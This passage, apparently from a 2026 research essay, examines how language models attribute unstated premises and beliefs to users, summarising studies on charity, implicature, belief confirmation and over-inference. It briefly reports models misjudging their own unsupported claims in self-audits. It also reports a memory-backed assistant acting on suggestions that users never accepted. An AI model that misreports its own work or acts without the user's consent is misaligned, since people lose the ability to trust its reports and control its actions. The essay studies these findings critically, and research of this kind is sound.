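The claim about training is hard to deny, but it proves less than it seems to, because people also get their sense of what is reasonable from somewhere and can still understand others. The training text contains many incompatible views, and the model can infer from the conversation what this user thinks. However, developers usually train chatbots further to prefer some answers over others. This could give a model fairly consistent standards for judging arguments, even though its original training text had none.

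A charitable model still has to choose a premise that supports the user's conclusion. Even if it normally favours keeping streets open to cars, it would have to supply a reason for closing this one. Stevens describes the danger that an interpreter puts forward what they would say if they were arguing for the other person's conclusion. A charitable model might therefore attribute its own idea of a good reason to a user whose conclusion it would normally reject.

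For example, the parent might believe that a city must never expose children to avoidable danger, however much this inconveniences drivers. A model trained to prefer balanced answers might instead supply the more moderate premise that the benefit to the children outweighs the inconvenience. This premise is easier to defend and supports the same conclusion. But the parent thinks it is wrong to weigh children's safety against convenience, so the model has replaced the parent's moral principle with one the parent rejects. If the parent had been weighing the two, the same premise would have been accurate.

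The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a model following strong charity is likely to misrepresent users whose standards differ from its own, especially when they write little. A model could also make the same errors by choosing a familiar premise, since a premise about costs and benefits may be common in writing about city streets.

An experiment could test whether charity or familiarity explains the false attributions. Researchers could ask people to record which premises they accept and then write short arguments that leave those premises out. They would tell a model to make some of the arguments as strong as possible and, for the others, to predict what the writer thinks. If charity is responsible, asking the model to strengthen an argument should produce more false attributions, and these should tend towards claims that the model rates highly when asked directly.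 If familiarity is responsible, the errors should tend towards common claims, whether or not the model rates them highly.

### Straw men and steel men

A straw man makes someone's position easier to attack, while a steel man makes it stronger than they stated it. Paglieri quotes Walton, who describes excessive charity as a reverse straw man because it makes a bad argument look good by misrepresenting the arguer's position. An interpreter who strengthens a paraphrase that is too weak may therefore replace one misrepresentation with another.

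An added premise can strengthen an argument in one way and weaken it in another. A charitable interpreter might add the rule about school routes to make the main street argument valid, but the rule is easy for a critic to attack. Lewiński reports a similar complaint by Walton and Chris Reed that charitable interpreters often create a kind of straw man by attributing premises the arguer never endorsed.

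People may notice a straw man of their view more easily than an improved version of it. The parent would probably object if a model said that the parent wanted to ban all cars from the city, but might not object to a well-organised argument about accident rates and alternative routes, even if they had never thought about either. The argument could be useful as a suggestion, and the parent might be grateful for it. It becomes a misattribution if the model presents it as what the parent meant, or later assumes that the parent has thought about alternative routes.

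People also create straw men without intending to. Stevens cites research by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber on people's tendency to notice flaws more easily in arguments whose conclusions they reject. Someone with this bias may settle on a weak reading immediately and never realise there was a better one. Stevens suspects that adversarial debate makes this worse, because people who want to win have a motive to misread their opponents.

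She adds that whether a reading is implausibly weak may depend on who judges it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British survey about the BBC that shows how large such differences can be. Among left-wing respondents, 41% thought the BBC had a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% thought it had a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one. The respondents were judging a broadcaster, not a paraphrase of their own views. But if judgments of paraphrases vary in the same way, researchers who ask a panel to rate whether a model has represented someone fairly should check which side the panel members are on, and should also ask the person whose view it is.

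## What a user's own words commit the user to

Charity and parsimony are rules for choosing a premise when the user's words leave the choice open. But users often commit themselves to more than they state outright. A user who complains that the council ignores "the speeding on the main street" is committed to the claim that people speed there, although the complaint is about the council.

A model can have four grounds for attributing a claim to a user, from strongest to weakest: the user asserted the claim, the user's wording presupposes it, the wording implicates it, or the user's argument needs it. In the main street example, the user asserted that the city should close the street to cars and that children cross it on their way to school. Attributing any other claim to the user requires one of the three weaker grounds.

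### Presupposition

A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. Suppose a user writes, "The city should stop ignoring the speeding on the main street." The sentence states only what the city should do, but it takes for granted that drivers speed there and that the city has been ignoring this.

A sentence keeps its presuppositions when someone negates it or turns it into a question. "The city shouldn't stop ignoring the speeding" and "Should the city stop ignoring the speeding?" both still take the speeding for granted. An asserted claim is lost under the same changes. For example, "Do drivers speed on the main street?" leaves open whether they do. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?", which presupposes a false claim about London without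 asserting anything.

The user's sentences presuppose little more than that cars can use the street now. The negation, "The city should not close the main street to cars," still presupposes this, but it does not presuppose that the traffic is dangerous. A model therefore cannot justify the premise about danger as a presupposition of the user's words.

The test needs care with conditionals. In "If the city hires a crossing guard, the guard will need a shelter", the phrase "the guard" normally presupposes that there is a guard, but the user has not said that the city has one. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) describes theories on which, if B presupposes p, the sentence "if A, then B" presupposes only A → p. Here that is the trivial claim that if the city hires a guard, there will be a guard. For "If it rains, the guard will need a shelter", the theories predict only the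 presupposition that if it rains, there is a guard, but a listener would conclude that there is a guard whatever the weather. Linguists call this difficulty the proviso problem. A model should therefore check whether the "if" clause introduces what the rest of the sentence takes for granted.

### Implicature

An implicature is a claim that a speaker suggests without stating. The listener works it out from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Suppose a chatbot asks the user whether a crossing guard would be enough, and the user replies, "The last one quit after a month." The user suggests, but does not state, that a guard would not be enough.

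Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The user could have written, "The last one quit after a month, but a better-paid one would do." Trying to cancel a presupposition in the same way produces a contradiction, as in "The city should stop ignoring the speeding on the main street, and nobody speeds there."

The premise about danger passes the cancellation test. After the two original sentences, the user could add, "The cars aren't going to hit anyone, but the fumes are bad for the children's lungs." So the premise is at most an implicature.

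But the rule about school routes also passes the cancellation test, because the user could add, "I don't think the city should close every street that children cross." Being able to cancel a claim shows only that the user did not assert or presuppose it. An implicature must also be something the user apparently meant the reader to infer. The danger meets this condition because it explains why the user mentioned the children, but the rule does not, because a reader can make sense of the message without it.

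### Ranking the grounds

The ranking follows what it would cost the user to reject the claim.

| Ground | Example | Claim a model might attribute | If the user rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Children cross the main street on their way to school." | Children cross the street. | The user has to retract the statement. |
| Presupposition | "The city should stop ignoring the speeding on the main street." | Drivers speed there. | The user has to reword the sentence. |
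| Implicature | "The last crossing guard quit after a month." | A guard would not be enough. | The user can add a clarification and keep the sentence. |
| Need of the argument | The two original sentences | The city should close every street that children cross on their way to school. | The user can keep both sentences and rely on another premise. |

The order is not strict. A user may copy the phrase "the dangerous crossing" from a headline without thinking about whether the crossing is dangerous. A deliberate hint elsewhere in the message would then be better evidence of what the user thinks.

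Sentences that mention a claim also differ in how far they commit the user to it. "The traffic might be dangerous" commits the user only to a possibility. "My neighbour thinks the traffic is dangerous" commits the user only to a claim about what the neighbour thinks, and "Suppose the traffic is dangerous" commits the user to nothing.

Du and colleagues tested whether such differences affect models. They expressed false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways and then asked yes-or-no questions about the facts. On average across 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, reports of someone else's belief and claims with "might" were less likely than most other forms to change the model's answer. This fits how weakly those forms commit the speaker to the claim. Suppositions did not fit the pattern, because they were more likely than most forms to change the answer.

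A model that goes along with a false claim is not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks about the capital may want an answer within the supposition. The study measured whether models went along with a claim, which is different from whether they attributed it to the user. A model can recognise that a user thinks London is the capital of France and still answer "Paris".

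### How well people and models read implied meaning

People often disagree about what a message implies. In *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), 51 people sorted 30 prompts by whether the writer was indirectly asking for information, asking for guidance or expressing a feeling. Their agreement was moderate (0.414). For the median prompt, 72% of them chose the most common label. For the most disputed prompt, only 43% did, so even a model that chose the most common label would have disagreed with most of them.

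The researchers wrote the prompts to fit the three categories, so ordinary messages may be harder to sort. The categories also describe what a user wants rather than what the user believes, but implied beliefs are probably no easier to identify, because a reader has to choose among far more than three possibilities.

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, avoided much of this disagreement by keeping only items on which at least four of five annotators chose the same reading. Each item is a question in a short context, with five comments that the speaker might be implying. In one, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Annotators took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

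On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88% and the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. The researchers chose these items partly because people and models had disagreed on them, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on typical questions. Models tended to choose readings that were more hostile than the annotators' or that needed assumptions the context did not support. If a user asked, "Does the council know that children cross here?", a model making this kind of error might conclude that the user thinks the council doesn't care about children.

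Arai and Ren tried prompts that warned models against these errors or led them through the context step by step. The prompts helped small models, raising GPT-5 nano's score on the full dataset from 41% to 73%, but made little difference to larger ones.

A model also has to notice when a user takes an implied claim back. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with a definition based on probability. A remark u in context c implicates a claim b if it makes b more likely than not to be common ground, and a later remark v cancels the implicature if it makes b less likely than before:

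- Implicature: P(b | c, u) > P(not b | c, u)
- Cancellation: P(b | c, u, v) < P(b | c, u)

Fifty of the items came from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," which suggests that they play golf near home. A later remark that the house is taking up their time weakens that implicature. People recognised both the implicature and its cancellation in 72% of these conversations. Of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning did best, at 40%.

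Most of the difficulty was in recognising the implicature. People recognised it 78% of the time and the best model 60% of the time, while the other leading models in the comparison did worse than chance. Models did much better on invented two-line exchanges, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81% of the implicatures and people recognised 91%.

A model can also score well without using what the person said, as with BERT's choices between warrants. Two models correctly answered every item in which "some" implies "not all", even when the researchers hid the sentence containing "some".

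GPT-5.4 kept its interpretation in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but scored only 32% on remarks that strengthened or cancelled the implied claim. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from ten answers per item, so they would have missed small changes. If the result holds in longer conversations, the model might still give advice about collisions to a user who has explained that the problem is fumes.

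### Judging a reply and writing one

A model that can identify a presupposition may still mishandle it in its own answer. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared models' performance as speakers and as judges, using German prompts about politics with false presuppositions. A speaker succeeded if its answer rejected the presupposition. A judge succeeded if it agreed with human annotators about whether an answer had accepted the presupposition, rejected it, or was unclear.

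On one dataset, GPT-4o judged 63% of the answers correctly but rejected only 38% of the false presuppositions when it wrote the answers itself. On the other dataset, it judged 78% of the answers correctly and rejected 84% of the false presuppositions. The judges had an advantage because their instructions stated the false presupposition, which a chatbot has to find unaided.

Newer models showed the opposite pattern on a different task, choosing the word, such as "the" or "a", whose presupposition best fitted a story. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly every time, but they judged finished sentences correctly only 86% and 82% of the time. A model that correctly explains what a user's message presupposes may therefore still answer it badly.

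Suppose a user asks, "Why did the city remove the crossing guard from the main street?", although the city never had one. A model that invents a budget cut as the reason has correctly identified the user's assumption that there was a guard, but it has also confirmed that false assumption. It could instead say that it has no information about such a guard and ask where the user heard about one.

### Failing to credit a stated belief

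The opposite error is to deny that users hold a belief they have plainly stated. KaBLE, a benchmark by researchers at Stanford and Duke, tests for this with prompts of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, even if p is false, because the question is about what the user believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test, on 15 models. The models confirmed 54.4% of false beliefs stated in the first person, but 80.7% of those stated in the third person, as in "Mary believes that p."

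The journal version, from November 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. The questions came from 1,000 sentences, half true and half altered to make them false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release, reports that models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For third-person beliefs, the difference was 1.6%.

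Individual models' scores varied widely. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true first-person beliefs and 64.4% of false ones, while DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of the true ones and 14.4% of the false ones. On average, the newer models confirmed 62.6% of false beliefs stated in the first person and 95% of those stated in the third. All 24 models tested are now more than a year old.

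The third-person scores show that the newer models could usually distinguish a false claim from the fact that someone believes it. They may have done worse in the first person because people seldom ask a listener to repeat what they have just said, so "Do I believe that p?" can sound like "Am I right about p?" "Does Mary believe that p?" doesn't sound like a request to check p. If so, some of the errors come from reading an implied question into the user's words.

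A change of wording supports this explanation. Dolan reports that when the question became "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. The word "really" can make a listener doubt either the claim or the speaker's sincerity, so part of this drop may come from a reasonable reading of the question.

### How phrasing changes the result

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The average gap between a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain", so neither weak nor strong wording protects a user from this error. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate on false claims when the user stated a confidence level from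 0% to 80%, but their accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

For "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14 points, meaning models were less likely to confirm the user's doubt when the claim was true. Doubting a true claim is also a mistake, so this fits the other results. In both cases, models were more likely to deny that the user held an attitude when the user was wrong to hold it.

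The models' written reasoning points to the cause. In 43% of a sample of 9,000 answers, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, 25% of these answers were right, compared with 76% of the others. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also added instructions that required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the models confirmed users' attitudes towards false claims.

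| Wording | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A one-sentence instruction not to fact-check removed more than half of the errors in two of the four rows and more than a third in the other two. This weakens the claim that models cannot distinguish belief from fact. Much of the time they can, but they assess whether the claim is true when the user has asked about the belief. Even with this instruction, the models confirmed 94.5% of true beliefs but only 80.7% of false ones with the first group of verbs.

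The size of the problem also depends on the model. Without the extra instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, so neither KaBLE study gives a figure for the chatbots most people now use.

### Correcting a belief and denying it

Suppose the parent writes, "I believe a car killed a child on the main street last year," but no such accident happened. A model could correct the belief by replying, "There was no fatal accident on that street last year." That is a claim about the street, which someone could check against accident records. Replying "You don't really believe that" would be a claim about the parent, and accident records are no evidence for it.

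The parent can believe that p when p is false, and a correction makes sense only in that case. But nobody can know something false. If the parent had written "I know that a car killed a child there", the model could describe the parent as believing this but not knowing it.

Facts about the user may sometimes give a model good reason to doubt that the user believes what they said, for example if the user is joking, playing a role or has just said the opposite. The claim being false is a much weaker reason, because people hold many false beliefs.

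In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the KaBLE research, gives the example of someone who believes that humans use only 10% of their brains. When ChatGPT was asked what fraction this person believes is used, it explained that the idea is a myth instead of answering. Zou argues that a model needs to acknowledge such beliefs to give that person suitable advice. A tutor, for instance, cannot clear up a student's confusion without first identifying it.

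Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction against fact-checking could also stop a model from making corrections that users need. The model might confirm the parent's mistaken belief about a fatal accident, and the parent might then repeat it to the council. The model would do better to tell the parent, "You mentioned a child's death last year, but there was no fatal accident on the street."

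## How often models attribute views users have not expressed or do not hold

Nobody appears to have asked people, in a published study, whether they hold the premises a language model supplied for their arguments. Chittleborough's interviews with five student writers are still the closest match, but human readers supplied the assumptions there. In related work since 2025, researchers have measured whether people recognise themselves in a model's inferences, whether a model's claims about a user go beyond what the user said, how well a model estimates someone's values, and how readily it guesses who someone is.

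### What the rate would count

Suppose 200 users each send a chatbot a short argument like the one about the main street. The chatbot supplies two missing premises for each argument and treats them as the user's own views. Researchers then ask each user about those two premises. In this invented example, the users hold 240 of the 400 premises, reject 60, and had never considered the other 100.

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Rate |
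|---|---|---|
| A premise the user rejects, out of all premises | 60 ÷ 400 | 15% |
| A premise the user rejects, out of those the user had a view on | 60 ÷ 300 | 20% |
| A premise the user rejects or had never considered, out of all premises | 160 ÷ 400 | 40% |

The 15% rate is how often a user would object that they don't hold the view the model attributed to them. The 20% rate excludes users who had no view. The 40% rate includes every premise the user was not already thinking of as true.

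People hold many beliefs they have never thought about. A user who had never considered whether a moving car can injure a child would still believe that it can. If a false attribution means attributing a belief the user does not hold, 40% may therefore be too high, because it counts all 100 unconsidered premises as false attributions. Researchers would need to separate the premises the user took for granted from those on which the user had no opinion, and the false attribution rate would then fall somewhere between 15% and 40%. They would also need to record people's views before showing them the model's premises, because people may accept a view after hearing that they hold it.

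The share of users affected is a separate figure. If the 60 rejections come from 54 people, 27% of users reject at least one premise. The rejections could also come from as few as 30 people (15%) or as many as 60 (30%). This share is larger in longer conversations. If each premise had an independent 15% chance of rejection, a user who received ten premises would have an 80% chance of rejecting at least one.

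These figures also do not show whether the users' words supported the premises. Other readers would have to judge that from the conversation. A full account would also include the opposite error, denying a belief the user has stated, which KaBLE measures. Most existing studies provide only one of these counts.

### What people say about inferences from their own chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked users whether a model's conclusions about them were accurate. They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history and draws further conclusions about matters such as identity, relationships and goals. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 of these conclusions on a five-point scale. They rated 77.2% as accurate and 7.0% as neutral, which leaves about 16% rated as inaccurate.

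Some of the errors occurred because the tool treated everything in a chat as a statement about the user. When one participant pasted in a job description, the tool attributed a detail of the job to the participant. It also inferred a lasting habit from another participant's single request.

The 16% does not measure how often models supply premises that users reject. Participants chose about half of the conclusions because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they seemed sensitive, so the sample could be more or less accurate than the tool's conclusions overall. The tool could also draw on a long chat history, while a model answering the main street argument may have only two sentences. The conclusions were about participants' lives and personalities, which people may find easier to judge than the premises of an argument.

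*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu et al., 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 65 users for later conversations. The users had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without an explicit request from the user. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each note with the user's chat history. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

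By this measure, about 9% of the notes were poorly supported. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated this note as weakly supported, although most people would make the same guess and it is probably true. The researchers did not ask the users whether the notes were accurate.

The 9% could be too high, because GPT-4o could not see files users had uploaded and may have missed evidence in them. It could also be too low, because the history GPT-4o read included earlier notes, so a mistaken note could count as support for a later one. Only about 6% of the notes recorded beliefs, even counting values and ideas about oneself, while about 38% recorded wishes or preferences. People often tell a chatbot what they want so that it can help, but they have less reason to state the beliefs behind the request.

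### Claims that go beyond three facts

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, report a much higher rate of unsupported claims. Their test, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about an invented user and asks it to write something personal for that user. One of the 150 invented users, Alex Chen, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. Alex also has a profile that the model does not see. It includes the facts that Alex is introverted but friendly and cooks Italian food.

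A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, divides each response into separate claims about the user and sorts them into four categories:

- **Grounded:** The claim restates a fact, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable:** The claim is one common-sense step from a fact. For example, a user who is still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype:** The claim relies on what people expect of a group, such as that Alex's apartment is modern and functional because Alex is a software engineer.
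- **Fabricated:** Nothing in the three facts supports the claim, such as that Alex wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure.

Sun and colleagues call the last two categories over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

The 12 models tested produced 143,616 claims. On average, 25.9% of a model's claims were grounded, 32.5% were reasonable, 10.5% were stereotypes and 31.1% were fabricated. The combined share of stereotyped and fabricated claims averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

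A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred. When they disagreed, the person was usually stricter. The person counted 14 of 100 claims the judge called reasonable as over-inferred, and accepted six of 200 the judge called over-inferred. If the person's labels are typical, the average rate would rise to about 46%. The judge therefore does not seem to have exaggerated the problem by applying the rules too harshly. But the person followed the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show that the rules are sensible.

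The rates for the six tasks show why this matters.

| What the user asks for | Over-inferred claims |
|---|---|
| A description of what the model thinks the user's home looks like | 57.8% |
| A convincing letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| A guess about what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| A weekend itinerary for a city the user has never visited | 38.7% |
| A dating profile | 28.5% |
| An idea for a $100 birthday gift | 27.0% |

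Nobody could describe Alex's home from facts about climbing and a cat. But the user asked for a guess and the instructions tell the model to be specific, so a model that imagines warm lighting and a few plants is doing what the user wanted. The letter is more troubling because if a model writes that Alex has "demonstrated exceptional leadership", an employer may take it as a fact.

The judge also does not count the request itself as evidence about the user. In the itinerary task, it marks the claim that the user is planning a weekend trip as fabricated if none of the three facts mentions a trip, though most readers would think the request supports that claim fairly well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is therefore an upper bound for tasks that presuppose such things.

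These objections weaken the 41.6% figure but don't explain all of it. In the birthday task, a model could simply suggest climbing equipment because Alex climbs, yet 27% of the claims were over-inferred. The responses averaged about 13 claims each, although the models had only three facts to work from.

None of the six tasks involves an argument. If the judge applied its categories to the main street example, it would probably classify the premise about danger as reasonable and the view that cars do not belong in cities as fabricated. How often a model supplied each kind of premise would depend on the request. A request for a persuasive speech might produce many more invented beliefs than a request for a list of possible objections.

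### Unsupported claims and false ones

A claim can count as over-inferred even if it is true. If a model wrote in Alex's dating profile that Alex loves cooking Italian food, the judge would label this fabricated even though it matches the hidden profile. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because a real chatbot has no hidden profile to consult. MirageBench therefore measures unsupported attribution, so its 41.6% is not the share of false claims.

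The judge also compared each claim with the hidden profile and marked it correct, partially correct, incorrect or unverifiable. But Sun and colleagues do not report an error rate for the six tasks. They report one only for a separate test, in which they asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, and 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims were incorrect.

Sun and colleagues contrast these low rates with the high over-inference rates in the six tasks, and argue that models know some inferences are unwarranted but make them anyway when nobody is checking. The comparison does not show this, because the low rates count claims that contradict the profile, while the over-inference rates count claims that the facts do not support. A model could list many unsupported claims and still have a low rate of incorrect ones if the profile confirmed them or did not cover them.

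Even a published rate of contradictions would give only a minimum for false claims, because some claims cannot be checked. For example, a profile of 15 attributes does not show whether Alex's apartment has warm lighting, and researchers cannot ask Alex, who is fictional.

The results for different kinds of invented user also show that a claim can be unsupported without being false. A third of the users fitted common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and the models over-inferred 44.8% of their claims about them. Another third defied expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the rate for them was 37.0%. All 12 models had a higher rate for the first group than for the second. The rate for the remaining users, who were neutral, was 43.9%.

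Sun and colleagues take the difference as evidence that stereotypes affect what models write. But the models saw only three facts about each user, and unusual facts may give a model more to write about. For example, one user was a kindergarten teacher who had just knitted a scarf and lifted 500 pounds, and a model could write much of a dating profile from those facts without inventing anything. The rate for neutral users fits this explanation, since it was almost as high as the rate for users who matched the stereotypes.

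The lower rate also doesn't mean that models describe unusual people more accurately. A guess based on a stereotype is more likely to be wrong about someone who defies it, so these users could have received fewer unsupported claims than the others but more false ones.

### Can models catch their own guesses?

Sun and colleagues also had each model sort the claims in its own responses into the four categories. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as over-inferred, compared with the judge's 48.7%, and Kimi K2.5 classified 58.2%, compared with the judge's 43.1%.

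Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judge-assessed rates of over-inference was −0.60, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. On this estimate, models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. With only 12 models, however, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and widens to between −0.87 and +0.14 after accounting for some models belonging to the same family, so the data are compatible with no relationship. They still give developers good reason not to choose a model on the basis of how few unsupported claims it reports, because models seem to differ in how strictly they label their own work.

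A model's self-audit was more useful for comparing its own responses with each other. Given one response with more over-inference than usual and another with less, the self-audit of Qwen3.6-plus, the best model on this test, would rank the two correctly 83% of the time. Qwen3-8B's would do so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This does not show that a model can identify which of its claims are unsupported. The models and the judge split the responses into claims separately, often in very different ways. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its responses, while the judge found 12. A user could learn from the self-audit that a response contains a lot of guesswork, but would still need to know which claims to correct.

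### Guesses that stay in memory

If a chatbot saves its guesses about a user, an unsupported attribution can outlast the conversation that produced it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues gave the 12 models eight rounds of messages from each of two invented users and had each model update a profile of the user after every message. GPT-5.5's profiles averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4 nano's average rose only from 14.5 to 15, partly because the model replaced most of its entries each time.

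The instructions encouraged this growth by telling models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, but the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 inferred in the second round that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept this inference after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". This is not clearly a failure, since the user might have visited cities for work. The pilot shows that guesses can accumulate, but it had only two invented users, so it cannot show how often this happens in real use. If 5% of the guesses in a profile of 125 were false, about six would be errors.

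A memory system can also save a model's own suggestion as if the user had agreed to it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 invented scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts the offer in one version and moves on without responding in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it on its own only if the user accepted the offer.

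An assistant using the model Qwen3.8-Flash and the memory system Mem0 carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. The rate rose to 53% when the researchers gave the assistant the content of the proposals but didn't tell it whether the user had accepted them.

These scenarios concern permission rather than belief, but a chatbot could misattribute a missing premise in the same way. Suppose it tells the main street user that the argument depends on the traffic being dangerous, and the user then asks when the council meets. If the chatbot saves "User believes the traffic is dangerous", it has recorded its own reconstruction of the argument as the user's view.

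### Estimating values from a month of chat

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared a model's estimates of people's values with what those people reported. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, chatted with a bot called Day for about a month and sent it 159 messages on average. They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, rating how well 57 short descriptions fit them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The descriptions cover 19 values, including achievement, tradition and concern for nature. A language model then read each person's chats and completed the questionnaire on their behalf.

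On average, the model's rating matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time, so it was off by at least two points on more than a third of the ratings. This was better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Random guesses would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the participant's answer.

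Some of the model's success may also reflect values that most people share. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, it came within one point 74.6% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement with participants was only 0.01. This can happen if almost all participants rate a value highly and the model does too, since it can then score well without having learned how participants differ. The result for achievement is better evidence that the model had learned something about individuals, because it came within one point 79.4% of the time and the corrected agreement was 0.41.

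The model tended to overestimate how much users valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Govier's warning about charity would predict this if training had made the model treat independence as the more reasonable value. But the topics of conversation could produce the same pattern. People in their twenties may talk to a chatbot about their plans more often than about their family's customs, and the model sometimes treated a user's not mentioning something as evidence of what they valued.

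For example, one participant had never discussed whether his country was secure and stable. The model rated this value at 2, with the explanation "not really something I think about", while the participant had rated it at 5. After reading the explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. The model used this as evidence that wealth did not matter to him and rated its importance at 2, while he had rated it at 5.

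In other cases, the model was wrong but had better grounds in the participant's words. One woman had told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model concluded with 95% confidence that avoiding shame was extremely important to her and rated it a 6. She had rated it a 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. A human reader might well have made the same mistake.

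The participants also saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart and five chose the model's. If the charts had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the questionnaire chart was better.

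Some differences that look like the model's errors may be errors in the participants' own questionnaire answers. One participant who preferred the model's chart realised that she had misread some questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose middle answers, and that she might answer more like the model if she retook the questionnaire.

A person's conversations with one listener also show only part of what they value. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, had a model infer the values that 18 people expressed in 79 sets of messages to friends, family, colleagues and others. Before seeing the results, the participants described how they thought their values differed between these relationships. Their descriptions matched the model's results more often than chance would predict (odds ratio 1.78, where 1 means no association). The café owner might likewise talk about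 customers with a supplier and about children with the council, so a chatbot that helps only with letters to the council would see only what the owner says about children.

### Guessing who the user is

A model may also guess a user's background from a question and then attribute to them views it associates with that background. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step. It gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no information about the person asking, and required them to infer the person's gender, race, wealth, education, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. In the paper's example, a model decides that someone asking what to know before going on a cruise is a wealthy, educated white woman from a city.

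The researchers measured how often a model gave an answer instead of saying that it could not tell:

response rate = questions for which the model named a group ÷ all questions

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a demographic group almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly chose white, urban, wealthy and highly educated, and most chose male more often than female. A single rate for all language models would hide this variation, and most of these models are now old.

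Panda and colleagues count every guess as a mistake because the questions give no evidence. But they told the models to guess, so the study measures how readily models comply. It does not show how often models make these guesses on their own, or how often the guesses are wrong. The models guessed much less when instructions encouraged them to decline.

Some models were cautious about only certain subjects. Qwen2.5-72B guessed the person's education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom guessed their race or gender. It may have learned to avoid these two sensitive subjects but not unsupported guesses in general. The study did not cover political or moral views, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also avoid guessing the beliefs behind a user's argument.

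### When someone else's words change the attribution

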